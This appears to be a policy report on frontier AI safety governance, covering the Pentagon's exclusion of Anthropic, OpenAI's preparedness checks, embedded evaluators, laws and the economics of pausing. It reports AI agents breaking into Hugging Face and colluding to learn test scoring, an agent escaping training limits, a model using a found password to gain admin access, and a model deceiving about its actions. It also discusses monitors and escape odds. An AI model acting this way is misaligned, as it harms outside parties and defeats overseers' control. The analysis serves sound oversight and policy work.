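| Law | A defence procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose actions count as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is bad intent necessary? | Yes | No |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
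| Result | The court blocked the decision permanently | The decision stands, by two votes to one |

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court did not reject the Californian judge's reasoning, because it was interpreting a broader law. The court accepted that the Pentagon had skipped procedures required before the exclusion, but considered the error harmless. The dissenting judge thought the broader law also required bad intent.

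The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a mission, and it had some evidence for this concern. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. There is also a democratic argument for the Pentagon's position, since voters can replace a government but not Anthropic's managers.

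That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to exclude Anthropic from other companies' defence work. Seventeen former national security officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, told the court in October that developers cannot keep their safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to such a designation. They also pointed out that the Pentagon was still interested in Claude Mythos, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic's models are a security risk.

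Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

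In the meantime, the exclusion remains in force, although contractors have to remove Claude only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the government could use the same power against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with what it wants to do. Anthropic could afford to lose the original contract, but a smaller developer that depended on defence work might drop its safeguards without being asked.

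## What should a project have to show before it trains or releases a more capable system?

Before a model becomes more capable or gains more access to the outside world, the developer should have to show that its safeguards match the model's abilities. This applies when training starts, as training continues, and when employees or customers begin to use the model. OpenAI is the best example because it published detailed accounts of its checks in 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong.

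OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the company's policy on dangerous AI abilities. Between August and November 2026, OpenAI added more rules, many of them for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Together they amount to four checks.

| Check | Evidence | Who judges | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | A written safety case, and a colleague's report on its weaknesses | Senior leaders of research and safety, and the chief scientist | Any one of them can stop the run |
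| During training | Tests on saved copies of the model, and live monitoring of its actions | Safety, security and research staff on call | They pause the activity |
| Before internal use | Tests of whether the model respects limits and whether monitors can follow its reasoning | OpenAI's safety reviewers | The model stays in a sealed environment |
| Before release | Tests of dangerous abilities and of the safeguards against them | An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends, and OpenAI's leaders decide | OpenAI withholds the model or limits its use |

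Everyone listed in the third column works for OpenAI, although the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees their decisions. Other developers also judge their own evidence. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) reports that Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and that Google DeepMind refers them to internal councils.

### Two thresholds for hacking

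OpenAI sets two levels of ability in advance, High and Critical. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience* defines a High model as one that can build a working attack on a well-defended system from a previously unknown flaw, or give meaningful help with a complex, stealthy intrusion. A model is Critical if it can do this kind of work alone against many hardened systems that society depends on, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a goal.

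A model that OpenAI rates High needs safeguards before release. One rated Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it, because it could do serious damage from inside the laboratory.

These thresholds measure what a model can do, not what it tends to do. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists undermining safeguards and deliberately underperforming on tests as "research categories", which OpenAI was still studying and had set no thresholds for. A model rated below Critical could therefore be prone to breaking rules without triggering the framework's requirements for development. OpenAI had not rated any model Critical by July 2026, when its agents attacked another company.

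### The Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

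No release check could have prevented this, because the agents were working inside OpenAI. The company had safeguards for its customers' use of its models but had not switched them on for the original test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, according to later tests, those safeguards would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and on reinforcement learning for its most advanced models, which it considered riskiest. It did not monitor all other runs in which a model could use tools.

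METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that leading developers' policies already called for testing during training and set conditions for halting development.

METR's account of the agents' motives deserves some caution. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three outside researchers had six days on site and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, wrote that these agents' analyses often left out key details or were wrong. He also said researchers lack good methods for overseeing many AI agents working together.

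OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and all tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity continuously and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of an important security boundary, they page the staff on call, who should pause the training or test unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

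OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. But in September an agent in training got past the restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* also mentions a "kill switch" that failed to stop a rogue agent. A developer should therefore have to test its means of stopping a run as thoroughly as it tests the model.

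OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a separate problem that summer, when a model built for very long tasks misbehaved during ordinary internal use in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew employees' access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited access. The company sees this as support for gradual deployment. David Robinson, who had worked on OpenAI's safety team, concludes instead that a company which fixes problems only as they appear will keep having failures. Gradual access limited the damage here, but it is a poor way to handle irreversible failures.

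### How Astra passed

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Although the evidence was preliminary, the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent.

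Acting on "cannot rule out" is a good rule because overestimating a model's capability does much less harm than underestimating it. If Astra had turned out to be less capable, OpenAI would have lost some weeks of work. If OpenAI had waited for proof, its staff would have spent those weeks running a Critical model under safeguards meant for a weaker one.

OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and found two previously unknown flaws in the process. In tests led by human experts, it also defeated the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

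The definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI described successes against only a few. The designation therefore depended partly on judgment, and OpenAI chose the more cautious classification. In the same announcement, however, it judged its safeguards good enough for release, and it began the rollout two days later.

Some of the evidence for those safeguards is weaker than it looks. Astra refused 91.5% of improper hacking requests in tests designed to get around its restrictions, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). In addition to refusals, OpenAI uses separate programs to check for misuse and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

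OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks with decoy targets nearby, to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems as a shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of the tests that simulated the original benchmark, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but how much a result of zero shows depends on the number of tests. After 100 tests with no attempts, for example, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, or 36 agents in a group of 1,200. A model might also behave better because it recognises the test.

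OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and planned to extend access to more defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

In September OpenAI cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and more likely to act without permission, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Testing only for hacking ability would not have caught either problem.

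### What a safety case would have to argue

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because an argument that a model is safe to train on computers with no internet connection does not show that it is safe to give to customers. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them for decisions about development as well as release.

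OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to predict than an aircraft or a reactor.

Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should train the model not to misbehave, contain it, and monitor it. During training, they should fix tasks that reward cheating and track whether the model can tell when it is being tested. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the programs that grade a model's work should not have access to its step-by-step reasoning. If a grader penalized a model for writing down a plan to cheat, the model might learn to cheat without writing the plan down, and monitors would lose their best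 evidence.

Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on a Chinese financial news site, describes how the review should work. A colleague who did not help write the safety case writes a dissenting report on weaknesses in its argument, and the training team has to reply. Each senior reviewer then has a separate veto. If nobody answers a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically, and if someone discovers a flaw that undermines the safety case, every affected run should pause. Executives' performance reviews take safety into account, and OpenAI should publish its findings after a serious incident.

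A good safety case would also have to estimate how likely the protections are to fail together, such as those meant to stop agents from escaping a training run unnoticed.

| | Failures are independent | Failures go together |
|---|---|---|
| Agents try to escape | 5% | 5% |
| Containment fails if they try | 2% | 30% |
| Monitors miss the escape | 10% | 60% |
| Chance of an unnoticed escape | 0.01% | 0.9% |

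The risk in the last column is 90 times as high, even though the agents are no more likely to try. A model that is good enough at hacking to break containment may also be good at avoiding monitors, and agents that cooperate can find weaknesses that one agent would miss. A safety case that treated each agent in the July test as isolated would have overlooked the risk from cooperation.

The developer should also state beforehand how much risk it will accept and which discoveries would invalidate the argument. Otherwise a team that has already paid for the computers can adjust its standard to fit the result. OpenAI's three vetoes help only if at least one executive is willing to stop a training run the company wants. The guidelines also don't cover internal use or release, which OpenAI reviews separately.

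Mowshowitz thinks the procedure might still not be enough, but that fully implementing it would be far better than current practice. OpenAI said in November that it had introduced safety cases. Outsiders can't yet judge how good they are, which is one reason to let evaluators inside the company.

### A common measure for thresholds

Each developer currently chooses its own thresholds. On 1 December, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared thresholds. Developers would have to prove that they have adequate safeguards before a model crosses each one. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the requirements at the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

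OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A more capable model usually has a lower perplexity. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. If those probabilities were 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words.

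Perplexity takes little compute to measure throughout training, and a model has less opportunity to disguise its ability than in a test of its behaviour. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code. A developer could use perplexity to decide when to run more thorough tests, but it can't replace tests of hacking or deception.

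### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer and can examine models that the public never sees. Altman promised in September that OpenAI would give outside evaluators "employee-like access", matching a pledge by Anthropic. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limit |
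|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI approves which employees its staff can talk to freely |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The agreed assessment covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
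| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

These assessments could test the claims on which a safety case depends. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. They will examine whether training has rewarded models for subverting control and whether tests can provoke this behaviour. They will also look for it during internal use and check whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, which Transluce and OpenAI hope to follow with about eight more weeks in early 2027.

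Apollo's right to publish is fairly strong. Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can publish something an OpenAI employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal.

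The evaluators have far less access than an employee. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships in the absence of a common standard.

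Mowshowitz also notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That is the most serious omission, because the July incident happened where OpenAI had not applied safeguards it already had.

Independence is also uneven. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reports that the company said they had mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Even if that is accurate, the dismissals may make other employees more reluctant to talk to outsiders.

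OpenAI has therefore kept part of Altman's promise. It gives credible outsiders access and lets them publish, but the access is brief and limited to narrow subjects. METR had more time inside Anthropic, although Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

### What the law requires

None of the measures below makes a developer get an outsider's approval before it trains a model.

| Measure | Status | Main duties | Strongest sanction |
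|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026 | Test the most capable models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Withdrawal from the EU market, and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, summarise risks from internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
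| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Follow safety protocols and set up internal monitoring teams | None |
| Frontier Act | A bill in Congress since July 2026 | For the largest developers, publish a framework, report incidents within 72 hours, undergo independent audits | The commerce secretary could suspend development, internal use or release |

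The European Commission has the strongest powers now in force. It can demand information, test a model itself and order a developer to reduce a risk. A 3% fine on a company with $50 billion of annual revenue would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

Developers still apply these laws mainly to models they release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which maps the company's procedures onto the European and Californian rules, covers models that OpenAI has released, but it covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight. California does require large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, which is a useful start.

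Short reporting deadlines would not have helped much in July, because a developer can only report an incident it knows about, and OpenAI identified its agents' role a week after the attack had ended. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, says in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that developers should have to monitor their models for misbehaviour as well as report it. He also wants them to notify any organisation whose security their models have breached.

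Lehane supports Illinois' SB 315 and the laws in California and New York, and hopes similar state safeguards will become a national baseline. He also endorsed four bills that California's legislature had passed, including two on outside assessment. SB 813 provides for the state to designate qualified independent assessors, and AB 1405 sets registration and independence rules for AI auditors.

Lawsuits under general law can also force a company to produce documents that it would not show an evaluator. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

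The White House accord is much weaker. The Associated Press reports that six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI) signed the 308-word document and that the administration has not explained how it will monitor them. The voluntary commitments companies made under President Biden had more specific guidelines for tests and public reports. The accord may have had some effect, since OpenAI cites it as a reason for its embedded assessments.

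The Frontier Act would fill several gaps, especially by covering models that developers use internally. According to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, developers would have to send the Commerce Department confidential assessments of catastrophic risks from these models. The largest developers would also need an auditor licensed by the department. But the bill would block state laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports a concern that it would do so before the federal system was ready.

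The November elections made legislation more likely, but not certain. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. If they all support a bill, they will need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto from Trump, who opposes binding rules, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans. If the current Congress doesn't pass the Frontier Act before the new one meets in January, the bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

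Wiblin expects more from measures that both parties like, such as whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports and better security against model theft. Congress could attach some of these to a defence or spending bill that a president would find hard to veto. Committees can also question company staff under oath without new legislation.

### Cost, weak tests and large firms

The checks are expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it monitors. False alarms may cost much less. A run on 100,000 chips at $2 an hour costs $144 million a month, and ten false alarms that each stopped it for an hour would waste $2 million. The larger cost is delay when a developer has to rebuild its systems. But without the checks, others bear part of the cost of an accident, as Hugging Face did.

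The objection that the tests are unreliable is harder to answer. Models may have seen the questions, recognise that they are being tested, or hide what they can do, and internal use has exposed failures that earlier tests missed. A bad result is therefore much more informative than a good one. Developers should act on warning signs immediately, but should not relax containment because of one clean score. Tests built from real incidents help. OpenAI found that models which improved on such tests also behaved more safely in use.

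Rules can also favour large firms, which can afford auditors and lawyers and have the most influence over the standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a standards body by early 2027. Lehane responds that requirements should apply only to the few well-funded laboratories with the most capable models, and the Frontier Act would put heavier duties on larger developers.

A developer's size is an imperfect guide to how dangerous its models are. California's strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which has no product to sell, could train a leading model without reaching that threshold. A better rule would base the duties on a model's abilities and have the government pay for small developers' tests.

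## Can a funded developer afford to stop?

A developer that fails a safety check has to keep paying for its computers while it fixes the problem. International Business Times Australia reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes long-term cloud contracts payable "regardless of actual usage". David Hsu of the Wharton School points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race toward more autonomous AI, even though it admits that safety may not keep up. Whether Anthropic can pause depends on how much that would cost and what its rivals do in the meantime.

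### The price of two months

Anthropic's arrangement with SpaceX will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, which Anthropic expected to reach in December 2026 (Hindustan Times, 2026). If Anthropic used all of that capacity for training, then stopped for two months and left the chips idle, it would pay about $6.2 billion for computing power it didn't use.

The Nvidia chips that SpaceX supplies don't have to stand idle, though, because they can serve customers or run safety experiments as well as train models. Suppose half of them serve customers and earn just enough to cover their rent, while the other half run safety research that Anthropic values at half of what those chips cost to rent.

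| Use of the chips | Rent ($ billion) | Value of the work ($ billion) | Cost of the halt ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All idle | 6.2 | 0 | 6.2 |
| Half on customers, half on safety research | 6.2 | 4.65 | 1.55 |

The second figure is much lower because the rent is due either way, so the halt wastes money only to the extent that the chips do less valuable work. Even $1.55 billion may be too high. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned nearly $7 for every dollar it spent on serving customers, and in the third quarter it rented extra chips at high prices because it couldn't meet demand. It would eventually run out of customers willing to pay full price, but it could easily have used two months of extra capacity that autumn.

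A training halt would also leave much of the capacity unaffected. When the first SpaceX deal was announced in May, Anthropic's compute chief, Tom Brown, wrote that the chips would be used for inference (running finished models for customers), according to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026).

The right to leave a contract matters more for a longer halt. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that either company could end the original deal with 90 days' notice. With such a clause, a developer that stopped for a year would owe three months' rent, or $9.3 billion at the full rate, instead of $37.2 billion. Anthropic and SpaceX have since made further agreements, which may have different terms. The clause also let SpaceX, which owns a rival developer, take its chips back.

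Anthropic had more than $200 billion in cash after its share sale, so two idle months would use about 3% of it. Falling behind rivals could cost the company much more.

### What a rival gains

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Revenue grew by nearly half in the third quarter, to about $17 billion. If all of that growth depended on new models and each arrived two months late, revenue would be more than a fifth lower, a loss of nearly $4 billion a quarter. The actual loss would be smaller, because some growth comes from customers finding more uses for existing models. But unlike the one-time cost of idle chips, the loss would recur every quarter while growth stayed that fast.

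If a developer's rivals stop too, customers have nothing newer to buy, so most of its revenue is postponed instead of lost. Suppose two developers, Alpha and Beta, each expect a profit of $10 billion. Halting costs a developer $1 billion directly, and one that halts alone also loses $8 billion of profit to the other. Each developer that continues creates a risk of an accident that costs each of them $4 billion on average. Such a shared cost is realistic, since Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious incident involving any developer's AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

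| Profit in $ billion (Alpha, Beta) | Beta halts | Beta carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **Alpha halts** | 9, 9 | −3, 14 |
| **Alpha carries on** | 14, −3 | 2, 2 |

Alpha and Beta each do better by carrying on, whatever the other does. So each carries on and makes $2 billion, although each would have made $9 billion if both had halted. An agreement to halt that both could trust would be worth $7 billion to each.

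The result changes if a developer that halts alone loses only $2 billion to its rival. Alpha then makes $1 billion more by halting than by carrying on, whether Beta carries on ($3 billion against $2 billion) or halts ($9 billion against $8 billion). In general, halting alone pays if the direct cost and the lost business total less than the accident losses the developer avoids, which are $4 billion here. That is more likely if the halt is short or the developer has a long lead.

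### The halts of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work in 2026 without waiting for anyone else.

| Developer | What stopped | Trigger | Length and restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run of that kind | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks for the first; the large run restarted on 28 August |
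| Anthropic, summer | Some outside hacking tests, and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Its models broke into real systems during tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | An agent reached an outside chatbot | No fixed date; OpenAI had to be confident in new safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model did not reliably stay within its authority | Cancelled |
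| Anthropic, November | The start of pretraining for its next model | None; the company raised its own standard | At least six weeks, until January |

Press accounts differ on why OpenAI stopped in September. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to an agent that bypassed a network filter on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. By mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 and agreed to let METR examine its largest reinforcement learning run, so it had probably resumed at least some of the work.

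Anthropic's summer halt followed four incidents in which a testing partner left the internet connected by mistake. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes one of them. An early version of a model kept trying to complete an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to become an administrator of another organisation's system. It then changed settings and opened someone's personal data. The sessions lasted 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were trying to evade human oversight.

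The November halt is the only one not prompted by an accident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection for its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company has already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring and is now moving more than 100 others. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. A halt costs much less when staff and chips have other useful work to do.

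Anthropic postponed a run that had not begun, although press reports called this a pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the prospectus had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in October, as a risk to investors. Anthropic released other models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

The financial evidence on these halts is thin. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but index funds had to buy them that day because the stock was joining a major index. OpenAI's annualised revenue was flat from September to November, after it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The more common explanation is that customers disliked GPT-6.2, although cancelling one model does make a developer depend more on the next.

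*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June, sets a stricter standard for what it calls a governed pause. Such a pause applies to building the next model, begins before release, and follows a rule that the developer accepted in advance. OpenAI's halts in August and September were mostly responses to accidents. Anthropic's November delay comes closer to a governed pause, but the company had set itself a new standard shortly beforehand and will itself judge when that standard is met.

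### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

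Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told TIME that stopping while competitors kept going would not have helped anyone. This is Alpha's reasoning in the table, plus the claim that the world would be less safe if careless developers took the lead. The argument is serious, but every developer that thinks itself more careful than the others can use it, and then nobody stops. The exception for a developer with a significant lead will also rarely apply, since Amodei himself says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

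Anthropic takes a similar view of slowing down alone in its prospectus. Mowshowitz notes the company's claim there that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use its models to build better ones. According to Yeni Şafak, the company also warns investors that its models may improve more slowly than those of rivals with fewer safety measures. In June, the company had said that a slowdown might be good for the world if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Tech Trenches dismissed that as "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse.

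Anthropic's conduct has been somewhat better than its policy. It delayed its next model in November although nobody else had agreed to delay theirs. Amodei also wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. But nothing obliges the company to do this again when it has less money or is further behind.

### Proposals for slowing down together

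In an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", employees of AI companies called on governments to pace the development of the most capable models. Amodei went into more detail in his September essay, proposing that developers admit embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace together, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

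In November, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Besides risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, he wants speed limits on AI that builds its own successors. The law would also let regulators block the training of a model that passes a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

The speed limit is a waiting period. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. If a developer finished a model every 90 days, used each one to help build the next, and stopped all work on the next model during the wait, a 75-day wait would cut its output from about four models a year to 2.2, and a 14-day wait to 3.5. In practice, researchers would keep working with the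 previous model, so the slowdown would be smaller.

Tim Fist, Saif Khan and their colleagues at the Institute for Progress would do less for now. They want the government to define when automated AI research becomes severely risky. They would encourage a developer that passed this threshold to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads existing AI faster. They are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks, so they start with measures that would be useful anyway. Little should be lost by taking these measures even if automated research never becomes dangerous, and they should not put careful developers or countries at a disadvantage.

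Their plan has a large financial advantage because it is close to the second row of the cost table. A developer would keep using its chips and serving customers, and would give up only some of its research. Lenders should therefore find the plan much easier to accept than a shutdown.

It would not satisfy those who think control of superintelligent AI is many years away. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible while the US seeks an international deal. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as the US could without losing (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that Amodei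 should say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. The question is fair because the argument about authoritarian states applies only to a pause they don't join.

### The case against slowing down

President Trump said in September that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. He argues mainly that tougher rules would let China win the AI race. But his administration accepts some coordination, and agreed with China that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

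Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. A company can therefore hold back a model by itself, but Meta was in an unusually good position to do so because Zuckerberg controls the shareholder votes and the company earns most of its money from advertising. Anthropic gets nearly all of its revenue from AI, so the same delay would cost it more.

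The strongest objection to stopping is that American developers could lose their lead to China. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If all American developers stopped for six weeks while Chinese developers continued, the Americans would lose roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead. With a 90-day wait for every new model, they would lose it much faster.

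How fast China would close the gap depends largely on chips. Transformer reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in comments that leaked in July that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a leading model but could get only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. Tighter export controls could therefore allow more time for a slowdown. But a White House official said that Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model, had probably been trained on smuggled Nvidia chips or on chips in Thailand accessed remotely, so the existing controls don't fully block access.

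Chinese developers also train on the outputs of American models. If those models improved more slowly, Chinese developers would have less to copy, though nobody outside the companies knows how much difference that makes.

### Checking a halt and making it legal

A rival will not trust a halt it cannot check. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day in January when training starts. The 14-day rule is even harder to check, because safety research is exempt and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research.

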